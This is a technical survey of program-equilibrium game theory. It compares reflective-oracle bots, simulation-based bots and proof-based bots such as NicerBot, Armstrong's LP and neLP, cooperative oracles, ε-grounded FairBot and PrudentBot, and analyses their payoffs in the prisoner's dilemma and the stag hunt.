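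With a reflective oracle, whether two copies meet this condition depends on what they know. If a player knows that each copy cooperates with probability q, its own move gives no further information about the other's move, because the oracle's answers to separate calls are independent. So c and d are both q, and the evidential player defects too. If the player instead thinks that q is equally likely to be 1 or 0, it can infer q from its own move. Then c is 1 and d is 0, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

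*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory around this kind of uncertainty. Its players predict their own actions together with the rest of the world, so a player's action can be evidence about what players with similar programs will do. A player cooperates in the one-shot game if it has proof that its opponent is a perfect copy. More generally, if the players initially give the true world positive probability, they converge towards what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is approximately best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

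That does not guarantee cooperation, since the outcome depends on the players' beliefs. The paper proves that players who start with no belief in such a link behave exactly like ordinary Bayesian players, who treat their own actions as separate from the world. Starting beliefs that favour worlds with short descriptions do create a link, because a world whose players share code has a shorter description. The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a new construction for making predictions, the Reflective Universal Inductor.

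Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines evidential decision theory directly with a reflective oracle. His player applies Solomonoff induction to the joint sequence of its actions and observations, and plans one step ahead. He expects that learning from its own actions would affect how the player plays against copies of itself, but thinks this would probably require a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, a case he had not studied. The post's main theorem instead concerns whether a player that trusts its future self acts almost optimally, and Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken.

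Wyeth also raises a difficulty for players that know their own code. A player that reads its program may become nearly certain that it will cooperate, so to evaluate defection it must condition on something it considers almost impossible. His predictor never gives a finite history probability zero, so the calculation always has an answer, but he leaves open how the player would behave as these probabilities approach zero.

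## Can the bots or the oracle be designed to reach outcomes that are good for both?

The maximisers of Fallenstein and colleagues can play any game, but they defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. NicerBot cooperates but ignores the payoffs. Posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum describe two attempts to find a more general way to cooperate. Stuart Armstrong changed the bot so that it uses the payoffs to move towards outcomes that both players prefer. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues instead changed the oracle so that it selects a good fixed point whenever the bots allow more than one.

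### A bot that looks for joint improvements

In *reflective oracles and superationality*, Armstrong assumes that players see only each other's probabilities, not the details of each other's code, and that they share no source of randomness. His first bot, LP (for "locally Pareto"), queries the oracle for its opponent's probability of cooperating, r, and its own, q. It then checks whether some small change in the two players' strategies would make both better off.

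If there is no such change, LP does what the oracle predicts and cooperates with probability q. If there is one, LP does this with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it makes the move needed for the improvement.

A bot that always did what the oracle predicted could cooperate with any probability, because every prediction would come true. The ε step rules out most of these predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a joint improvement exists whenever q and r are both below 1. LP then cooperates with probability (1 − ε)q + ε. For the oracle's report to be true, this must equal q, which is impossible when q is below 1. So at every fixed point, at least one player is certain to cooperate, and the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

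LP checks whether a joint improvement exists, but not whether its opponent will act as that improvement requires. Because DefectBot never cooperates, a joint improvement exists unless LP cooperates with certainty. LP therefore cooperates and earns 0, while DefectBot earns 4. This outcome is Pareto-optimal but bad for LP.

Against CooperateBot, every value of q is a fixed point. CooperateBot already always cooperates, and any change in q helps one player at the other's expense. LP earns between 3 and 4, and CooperateBot earns between 0 and 3, depending on the oracle.

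### Adding a minimum payoff

Armstrong's second bot, neLP ("non-exploitable LP"), first checks whether its expected payoff is below the payoff it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can guarantee 1 by defecting. The oracle gives neLP each probability only to within a small error δ, much smaller than ε, so neLP defects only if its expected payoff is below 1 for every pair of probabilities within that error. Otherwise it acts as LP.

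Against DefectBot, neLP's payoff is 1 − q, where q is the probability that neLP cooperates. If the oracle reported a q well above 0, neLP would always defect, so q would be 0. If the oracle reported that q was 0, neLP would pass the check, find a joint improvement and cooperate with probability ε. The only consistent value of q is about δ, the threshold of the check, where the oracle answers at random and neLP passes about δ/ε of the time.

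For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, neLP passes about 1% of the time and cooperates with DefectBot with probability 0.001. It earns 0.999, and DefectBot earns 1.003. With the same ε, NicerBot earns 0.9 against DefectBot, and DefectBot earns 1.3.

Armstrong argues that two neLPs can't get stuck at the edge of the check before they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. One player gets less than 1 only if q is more than 3r, and the other only if r is more than 3q. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one player always passes the check and keeps raising its own probability until no joint improvement is left.

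So at a fixed point, one neLP (either one) is certain to cooperate, and the other cooperates with probability at least 1/3, because otherwise the first would get less than 1. The payoffs range from 3 each, when both are certain to cooperate, to 1 for the first and 3.67 for the other, when the other cooperates with probability 1/3.

Armstrong says that LP could reach any Pareto-optimal outcome against itself, which is true if the two versions have slightly different code. If the code and input are identical, both players are the same machine, so q equals r and both must cooperate with certainty. A reply in the comments explains that symmetry was avoided where possible to make the argument more general.

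| Opponent | LP's payoff and opponent's payoff | neLP's payoff and opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 and 4 | About 1 and 1 |
| CooperateBot | From 3 and 3 to 4 and 0 | From 3 and 3 to 4 and 0 |
| The same bot with different code | From 0 and 4 to 4 and 0 | From 1 and 3.67 to 3.67 and 1 |
| An identical copy | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Despite the "non-exploitable" in its name, neLP can be exploited to some degree. If a program cooperates with probability 0.34 whatever its opponent does, neLP cooperates fully because its payoff is still above 1. The program then earns 3.66 and neLP earns 1.02. So when two neLPs would earn 3 each, they are not a program equilibrium, since either player could earn more by switching to this program.

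### Rounding in the fixed-point argument

Armstrong claims that the improvement step can't run at a fixed point because ε is much larger than δ. This claim needs care, but it is correct if LP reproduces its own cooperation probability q exactly, by applying the copying procedure to itself. If the improvement step then runs with probability x, LP cooperates with probability q + xε(1 − q), which equals q only if x is 0 or q is 1.

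The claim fails if LP rounds its probability. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two copies of LP, which round to the nearest 0.001, each cooperate with probability 0.9964. Each copy rounds this to 0.996, finds a joint improvement, and cooperates with probability 0.9(0.996) + 0.1 = 0.9964. The improvement step runs every time but leaves the probability at 0.9964. The copies can therefore stop about δ/ε away from a Pareto-optimal outcome, instead of the δ that Armstrong gives. NicerBot has the same weakness, and the same remedies work for both bots.

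### Bots that demand a larger share

neLP would do better against LP and CooperateBot if its minimum were raised to 2. But two bots with this minimum can both defect against each other, because mutual defection gives each of them 1, and each responds to a payoff below 2 by defecting.

Armstrong instead lets each bot specify a region of acceptable outcomes, which includes mutual defection. The bot defects if the predicted outcome is clearly outside its region, and otherwise acts as LP. Two bots with moderate regions reach a Pareto-optimal outcome that both accept. A moderate bot and a greedier one also agree, because their regions overlap, but two greedier bots defect against each other.

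We can quantify such demands by comparing each player's gain over mutual defection, which is 3r − q for the bot and 3q − r for its opponent. Suppose the bot accepts an outcome only if its own gain is at least k times its opponent's. Ordinary neLP has k = 0, since it only requires that its own gain isn't negative.

| k | Highest q the bot accepts | Most that any opponent can earn | Payoffs against the same bot with different code |
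|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3r | 3.67 | From 1 and 3.67 to 3.67 and 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.67r | 3.4 | From 1.8 and 3.4 to 3.4 and 1.8 |
| 1 | r | 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 0.71r | 2.14 | About 1 and 1 |

(The figures ignore errors of order δ, and q can of course never be higher than 1.)

Two bots with demands k₁ and k₂ can both gain only if k₁k₂ is at most 1. For example, a bot with k = 2 and one with k = 1/3 can both gain. The less demanding bot, with k = 1/3, always cooperates and earns between 1.8 and 2.14. The bot with k = 2 cooperates with a probability between 0.6 and 0.71 and earns between 3.29 and 3.4. But two bots with k = 2 have k₁k₂ = 4, so they almost always defect.

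Armstrong concludes that a bot that does better against some opponents generally does worse against others. However, k = 1 is the lowest demand that stops every opponent from earning more than 3, and the highest at which the bot can agree with its own copy. A reply to Jessica Taylor's comment identifies NicerBot with the k = 1 version of neLP. The two bots reach the same outcome against their own copies, but they cooperate with DefectBot at different rates.

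### Getting stuck in the stag hunt

Unlike NicerBot, LP can play other games, but a search for small improvements can miss a large one. Armstrong's example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both Nash equilibria, but each player gets more in (Stag, Stag).

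Let the players hunt stag with probabilities s and t. The first player's expected payoff is 4st + 3(1 − s), and the second player's is 4st + 3(1 − t). If both raise their probabilities by the same small amount d, each payoff changes by about

(4(s + t) − 3)d.

At (Hare, Hare), where s and t are 0, each player would lose 3d. No small change helps both players, so two LPs can stay there and get 3 each instead of 4.

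Armstrong writes that both players can gain by moving towards stag only if one player's probability of hunting stag is above 3/4 or both are above 3/8. The formula gives a slightly wider condition, s + t > 3/4. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.3, for example, both players gain if each raises its probability by the same small amount. If the sum is below 3/4 and both players sometimes hunt stag, they gain by hunting it less, so LP moves towards hare.

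When the players' probabilities of hunting stag sum to exactly 3/4, no small change helps both players, and LP can stop there too. If both hunt stag with probability 3/8, each earns about 2.44, less than the 3 that hunting hare guarantees. neLP avoids this because it gives each player at least 3 in this game, but it can still settle at (Hare, Hare).

Armstrong's remedy is a bot called P, which raises its probability of hunting stag, even if this lowers its own payoff, until a joint improvement becomes possible. Two copies of P reach (Stag, Stag) if each can raise its probability to 3/8. To reach the same outcome with LP, P must raise its own probability to 3/4 without LP's help. Against an opponent that always hunts hare, P then gets only (3/4)·0 + (1/4)·3 = 0.75, instead of the 3 it would get by always hunting hare.

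### Sharing a source of randomness

With the standard payoffs, players who randomise independently can reach every pair of expected payoffs that coordinated players can reach. Armstrong points out that this is unusual. Suppose the payoff for defecting alone rises from 4 to 10. If the players use a shared coin flip to decide which of them defects, each expects 5. Without a shared coin, if both cooperate with the same probability, the best probability is two thirds, which gives each an expected payoff of about 3.67.

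Armstrong therefore adds a random process R, whose result both players see before they move. His bot GP ("globally Pareto") queries the oracle for the joint probabilities of both moves and R's result. If the outcome isn't Pareto-optimal, GP picks a better target, which may mix several pairs of moves. It then randomly chooses small sets of R's results, with total probability ε, and plays its part of the target when one of these results occurs.

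He states that GP must reach a globally Pareto-optimal outcome, but the argument has a gap if each player chooses its sets privately. For example, if the target in the game with the payoff of 10 is that each player defects alone half the time, then every result of R, averaged over the random choice of sets, is equally likely to make GP cooperate or defect. If both players already cooperate half the time regardless of R's result, the improvement step doesn't change this, and each earns 3.5 instead of 5.

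The players can close this gap by assigning a pair of moves to each result of R in advance. Each player follows this scheme with probability ε and otherwise acts as the oracle predicts. The only consistent prediction is then that both always follow the scheme. But both players must use the same scheme, which requires the kind of prior agreement that bots reading only probabilities were supposed to do without.

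### Choosing a better oracle

Two copying bots can settle at any shared probability q of cooperating, and both would prefer an oracle that makes q equal to 1. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes selecting such an oracle. Garrabrant developed the idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle whose choice among fixed points is, roughly, Pareto-optimal for the programs involved. Each program has a utility function, which Garrabrant suggests the programmer could write in a comment in the source code. The oracle must still give true answers, and every program follows its own code, so the choice matters only where more than one set of answers would be true.

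For two copying bots, a cooperative oracle selects q = 1. For two threshold FairBots, it selects (1, 1) over (½, ½) and (0, 0). It can't improve the outcome when mutual defection is the only fixed point, as is the case for two maximisers, or for a copying bot facing an opponent that always cooperates slightly less than the copying bot does.

This approach grew out of dissatisfaction with NicerBot. According to a comment on the *Cooperative Oracles* post about bargaining, the researchers wanted a bot that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited on average, even by ε. No bot that reads only its opponent's probability can do this. The plain copying bot has both properties only when the requirement is relaxed from every reflective oracle to cooperative ones.

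### What each player considers fair

The bargaining post gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes that the player accepts as non-exploitative. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one response that puts the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that is fair to everyone. The post's procedure selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from these.

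If both players refuse to cooperate more than their opponent does, their fair sets are q ≤ r and r ≤ q. The sets overlap where q = r, and the best point there is full cooperation.

The post's second example has greedier players. In the standard payoffs, suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which gives it 3.1 and its opponent 2.7. For every unit that a player gets below 3.1, it wants its opponent to get at least 0.1 less than 2.7. If its opponent cooperates with probability r, it therefore accepts cooperating with any probability q up to about 0.48 + 0.42r. The best outcome that two such players both accept is for each to cooperate with probability 0.83, which gives them 2.66 each.

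These players each lose about 0.34 by being greedy, whereas two of Armstrong's yellow bots lose almost all the gains from cooperation. But the gentler punishment is also more lenient towards DefectBot. The fair set allows a greedy player to cooperate with DefectBot up to 48% of the time, which would give DefectBot a payoff of 2.44.

A commenter on the post, apparently Armstrong, calls it "a proper version of what I was trying to do". Both approaches let each player decide separately which outcomes it will accept. As Garrabrant notes, this replaces the group's problem of finding a fair division with an individual problem for each player, but how a player should define fairness remains open. The procedure also doesn't specify which outcome to choose when several Pareto-optimal outcomes are fair to everyone. If one player is CooperateBot and the other accepts any outcome in which it doesn't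 cooperate more than its opponent, every q is fair and Pareto-optimal, so the choice is arbitrary.

### Why Pareto-optimality needs a restriction

Suppose a jailer wants the two prisoners to get as little as possible. The jailer has no moves, and its utility is minus the sum of their payoffs, which is −(2 + 4q) for two copying bots. Any increase in q helps the prisoners and hurts the jailer, so every q is now Pareto-optimal.

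A reflective oracle answers questions about all programs, and for each program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one. Any change to the oracle that helps one program therefore hurts another, so every reflective oracle is Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense.

The *Cooperative Oracles* post on stratified optima solves this using the dependencies between players. One player depends on another if its program or utility function refers to the other's output, directly or through a chain of other players. The jailer depends on the prisoners because its utility function refers to their moves. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer.

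A change from one consistent outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

- The player's own utility rises.
- No player that it depends on becomes worse off.
- Players that don't depend on it keep the same strategies.

An outcome is a stratified Pareto optimum if no player has such an improvement. Raising q from 0.7 to 1 is an improvement of this kind for either prisoner, because both prisoners gain and the jailer's loss doesn't count. Lowering q is not an improvement of this kind for the jailer, because it would make the prisoners worse off and change their strategies. So q = 1 is the only stratified Pareto optimum.

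With finitely many players, one always exists. The proof starts by choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome for a group of players that depend on each other but on nobody outside the group. It then fixes their strategies and repeats the procedure with the remaining players. In the example, the prisoners' strategies are settled before the jailer's interests are considered.

### Infinitely many players

An oracle has to deal with infinitely many programs, so there may be no first group to start from. The post gives an example in which a chain of players is numbered by all the integers, positive and negative. Each player tries to maximize its probability of outputting 1. If the previous player's probability is above zero, the player must output 1 with exactly half that probability. If the previous player's probability is zero, the player may choose any probability.

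In every consistent outcome, either all the probabilities are zero or some player is the first with a positive probability. In both cases, some player early enough in the order has probability zero and could raise it to 1. This reduces the probabilities of some later players, but their loss doesn't count because the earlier player doesn't depend on them. A still earlier player could always do the same, so no outcome is a stratified optimum.

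The post therefore also defines an almost stratified Pareto optimum for a player, which is either a stratified optimum for that player or an outcome that such optima come arbitrarily close to. In the chain, if the first active player outputs 1 with certainty, any given player's probability of outputting 1 falls towards zero as that first active player is moved further back. The all-zero outcome is thus an almost stratified optimum for everyone, although every player gets nothing and could do better.

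That looks like a weak guarantee, but the post argues that players with a reflective oracle respond to each other roughly continuously, so a suitable notion of optimality should reject an outcome only if it also rejects all outcomes sufficiently close to it. The weakening also affects only games with endless chains of dependency. The prisoner's dilemma has none, so the stronger condition can still be used there.

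### From strategies to oracles

The post's existence proof shows that, for any collection of players whose responses satisfy Kakutani's conditions, some consistent set of strategies is almost stratified optimal for everyone. It does not yet show that an oracle can produce those strategies by answering queries.

Later work in the series extended the existence result to reflective oracles, but only sketched the proof. It states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified optimal for all players, and fully stratified optimal for players in games without endless chains. This does not show that every consistent set of strategies has an oracle that produces it. Showing that required assuming that there are finitely many players, that they always halt, and that each player's strategy varies continuously with the others' probabilities. The copying bot and NicerBot satisfy the continuity condition,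 but threshold FairBot does not, because its response jumps at one half. Even so, each fixed point of two threshold FairBots has a reflective oracle.

The following example shows why this assumption is hard to drop. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above one half. Since the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B asks again, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0.

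| Chance x that the oracle answers 1 | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| About 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

Averaging the first two rows gives a strategy that makes the three moves with probabilities 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. B makes move 1 with probability 62.5% only when x is about 0.79, but the other two probabilities then don't match, so no oracle produces this strategy. B's possible strategies form a curve, not the convex set that Kakutani's theorem needs, so an argument that applied the theorem to strategies would have to include combinations that B can never play.

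### Who counts as part of the game

The definition of dependence also needs work. A commenter on the stratified-optima post changes the jailer example so that the third player must choose one prisoner to receive a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰. If the game is still zero-sum overall, everyone now depends on everyone else, and every shared q is an optimum again, even though the bonus is negligible. In reply, the post's author agreed that the notion is too binary and called better notions of dependency the most interesting direction for future work.

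The test is also based only on which queries a program makes, not on whether it uses the answers. If one of the copying bots asked the oracle about the jailer and ignored the answer, the jailer's utility would still count in the choice of q. Garrabrant calls this definition of dependence clunky. He later stopped working on the series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper. When someone asked years later whether the paper existed, he pointed to another forum post.

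### Doing without a benevolent oracle

Armstrong's bots work with any reflective oracle, but each needs both players' payoffs and must estimate its own behaviour and choose which outcomes to accept. Even then, they don't reliably reach the best outcome in the stag hunt. The copying bot is much simpler and loses nothing to DefectBot, but it is sure to cooperate with its copy only if someone has chosen a cooperative oracle, and the existence theorem for reflective oracles gives no reason to expect one.

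*Distributed Cooperation* tries to let the players make the selection. The procedure divides all combinations of strategies into small cells, and each player ranks the cells by the payoff at their centres. If one cell is better than another for some player and worse for none, every player ranks it higher. The players then rule out cells in rounds. To rule out a cell, a player adopts a way of responding that has no fixed point in that cell.

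In each round, a random assignment makes the players responsible for keeping out the cells already ruled out, and a player may also rule out its own least favourite remaining cells. The proof shows that as long as at least two cells remain, some assignment allows at least one more to be ruled out. The last cell must be Pareto-optimal among the cell centres, because every player would have ruled it out before any cell that was a Pareto improvement on it.

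A commenter pointed out that the procedure can miss a much better outcome. Suppose one centre gives three players 2, 2 and 3, and another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the third player does slightly worse in the second. But the second centre's cell may also contain a point that gives 100, 100 and 3, which the procedure never considers. The procedure may therefore end at 2, 2 and 3, and smaller cells don't guarantee a better result. The author accepted the objection and proposed to prove instead that the procedure comes within δ of an outcome that can't be improved for every player at once.

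## How do these bots compare with bots that simulate or prove?

FairBot also has versions that work without an oracle. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes two standard approaches, simulating the opponent's program and proving what it will do. Both have to avoid an infinite regress when two FairBots play each other.

### Simulating the opponent

ε-grounded FairBot replaces NicerBot's oracle query with a run of the opponent's program:

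```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent with the bot's own code as input and plays the move the opponent returns. Oesterheld published the bot in his 2018 paper. A comment on the forum LessWrong seems to have described the same algorithm earlier, before Taylor proposed NicerBot.

When two copies play, each run either cooperates at once, with probability ε, or runs the other program and copies its move. The chance that a chain of simulations lasts more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run always cooperates and each earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

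A player's chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 for ε = 0.01. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan gives (1 − ε)/ε, or 99, because he counts only the simulated runs. If one bot has ε = 0.01 and the other has ε = 0, the chain still ends, but it takes about 200 runs because only every other run can stop it.

Against DefectBot, the bot scores an average of ε less than it would from mutual defection. Halving this loss doubles the bot's running time against a copy of itself. NicerBot's copying procedure needs about two oracle queries on average, however small ε is.

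The simulation works step by step toward the result that the oracle reports directly. If the bot stops and defects after n runs, it cooperates with its copy with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Two NicerBots starting from full defection reach the same probability after n responses. With ε = 0.01, both processes need 459 steps to come within 0.01 of full cooperation.

### Why two simulations can run forever

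A stricter bot might cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulate its opponent twice and cooperate only if both simulations cooperate. Against a copy of itself, each run can start two more. If ε is below one half, each run starts more than one new run on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out how often such a process halts. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. Then f(0) = ε and

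f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)²,

because either the bot stops at once or both of its simulations must end within t − 1 levels. For ε = 0.1, the first values are 0.1, 0.109 and about 0.111, and they never rise above 1/9. In general, the limit is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. Each copy therefore runs forever with probability 8/9 for ε = 0.1, and with probability 98/99 for ε = 0.01.

With an oracle, the same rule always halts, because a query doesn't run the opponent. If two copies each cooperate with probability q, then q = ε + (1 − ε)q², so q is either 1 or ε/(1 − ε). Depending on the oracle, the copies may always cooperate, or they may cooperate only with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is also the probability that the simulating version halts.

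When a rule has several fixed points, simulation leads to the lowest one. A simulating bot cooperates only if its chain of simulations ends. If we count a run that never ends as a defection, the bot's probability of cooperating starts at 0 and rises toward the lowest fixed point as we allow longer chains. For the plain copying rule, the lowest fixed point is 0, and two copies simulate each other forever. ε-grounded FairBot succeeds because its lowest fixed point is 1.

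### Programs that imitate strategies for repeated games

Oesterheld's comparison with tit for tat generalizes to any repeated-game strategy that has an opening move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. The corresponding program makes the opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move.

Suppose A runs B, B runs A again, and this innermost run cooperates without simulating B. The innermost run corresponds to round 1, B's run to round 2, and A's real move to round 3. A's output is therefore its move in the last round of an imaginary repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε.

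The payoffs match for the same reason. The imaginary game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ends at round t with ε times that probability. The average payoff in the last round is therefore ε times the average total payoff, which equals the average total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds.

Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from, including how exploitable they are.

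The opening move determines what two copies do. If tit for tat opened with a defection, the corresponding program would defect outright with probability ε and otherwise copy its opponent. Every chain between two such programs would end in a defection, so both would always defect. If the opening move were a fair coin flip, each would cooperate half the time.

The construction covers only strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so its program would have to simulate both players. "Grim trigger" cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever, which requires the whole history. With ordinary simulation, both strategies would need several runs at each step and could fail to halt.

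### Searching for a proof

Proof-based FairBot doesn't run its opponent at all:

```
ProofFairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent(ProofFairBot) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because we can encode any text as a number. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

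It also cooperates with its own copy, though this is harder to predict. Each bot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out without hints what the two bots would do, and that all of them, himself included, answered wrongly at first.

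The reason is Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic proves a statement P whenever it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".

Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Surprisingly, if Peano arithmetic could prove the seemingly safe claim that "if the hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis was true. Peano arithmetic therefore can't, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable.

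Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with an identical copy of itself. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. Peano arithmetic proves this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and also give a version for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first bot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

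1. If A has a proof, the second bot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove line 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

The bots can therefore use different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems contain a common core strong enough for this argument.

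Proof-based FairBot guarantees cooperation with its copy and loses nothing to DefectBot. It can do both because it uses its opponent's code, from which it can prove that its copy cooperates. No bot that reads only its opponent's probability of cooperating can do both.

### Limiting the length of the proof

No algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof, so the bot above can't be run as an ordinary program. Critch makes a version that can by limiting the search to proofs of fewer than k characters. Two copies of this version cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small, the bot finds no proof and defects, even against CooperateBot.

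This requires a new version of Löb's theorem, because a proof about proofs of length k may itself be longer than k. In Critch's version, p(k) is a statement that depends on k, and f(k) is a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some fixed number.

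The theorem also covers any two bots with different code and different limits on proof length. Each bot must cooperate whenever it finds a proof within its limit that its opponent cooperates, and the limit must allow extra length for opponents with long programs. If both limits are sufficiently large, the bots cooperate with each other.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld agrees that ε-grounded FairBot is somewhat wasteful compared with proof-based FairBot. When ε is small, two copies of ε-grounded FairBot call each other back and forth for a long time, while the length of the proof that two proof-based FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on ε. He suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of runs from the right distribution without doing them. For ε-grounded FairBot, it could detect that each run only passes on the move "cooperate" and return that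 move immediately.

A proof search can still be very slow. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking every text of up to k characters quickly becomes impractical as k grows. A bot may also be unable to find a proof if the opponent's program is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which a simulating bot could simply run.

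### PrudentBot

Proof-based FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs of two statements:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with proof-based FairBot and with a copy of itself. It never cooperates with a bot that defects against it.

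PrudentBot searches for proofs in a stronger system, PA+1, for its test about DefectBot. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot unless it finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot never cooperates, but ruling out such a proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would fail to cooperate with its own copy.

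With PA+1, PrudentBot can prove that proof-based FairBot and PrudentBot itself both defect against DefectBot. That leaves only the first test, which is the same as FairBot's, so the argument from Löb's theorem works as before.

The table gives each bot's payoff against three opponents, with ε = 0.1 where it applies, and the work the bot does when it plays a copy of itself.

| Bot | Own copy | DefectBot | CooperateBot | Work against its own copy |
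|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 program runs on average |
| NicerBot | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.8 oracle questions on average |
| Copying bot | From 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 oracle questions on average |
| Proof-based FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | One proof search |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | Two proof searches |

### Do the different bots cooperate with each other?

Two players can cooperate even if their bots use different methods. Oesterheld proves this in a 2022 note for four bots: ε-grounded FairBot, proof-based FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, and a bot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Under two conditions, any two of these bots cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium.

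The first condition is that ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, the same limit as for NicerBot. The second is that θ is at most 1 − ε, where θ is a threshold in Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot. This version accepts an opponent if it can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The original PrudentBot would reject ε-grounded FairBot because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

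For example, if ε is 0.1, θ can be at most 0.9. With θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot and earns 1.3, while its opponent earns 0.9.

The proof for proof-based FairBot against ε-grounded FairBot is short. Let P be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with proof-based FairBot.

1. If P has a proof, proof-based FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If proof-based FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move.
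3. So if P has a proof, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, and both bots cooperate.

Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, but line 2 requires very little reasoning about chance. Oesterheld models a random program as a deterministic one that reads a string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for instance, the bot cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise runs its opponent, so the proof only has to check these two cases.

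Line 2 would also be true if ε were zero, because proof-based FairBot doesn't simulate anything, so there is no regress for ε to interrupt. A bot that simply runs its opponent and copies the move therefore cooperates with proof-based FairBot, although it would run forever against a copy of itself.

The remaining bot in the theorem doesn't need Löb's theorem when it faces ε-grounded FairBot. It has to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and that implication follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code.

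### Compatibility with the oracle bots

Oesterheld's theorem doesn't cover bots that use a reflective oracle, and nobody seems to have published a proof for such bots. If ε-grounded FairBot can run programs that call the oracle, though, its game against NicerBot is easy to analyze. NicerBot makes its queries and halts, so the simulation halts too. Both bots then have the response function ε + (1 − ε)r, and full cooperation is the only fixed point, as it is for two NicerBots.

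Proof-based FairBot is a more complicated opponent. It needs a limit on the length of its proofs, because the oracle's answers about a program that never halts may be meaningless. Its proof system also needs an axiom stating that the oracle is reflective. Oesterheld's argument should then apply. If proof-based FairBot cooperates, the oracle must report this correctly, so NicerBot cooperates too. That gives line 2, and the other lines stay the same.

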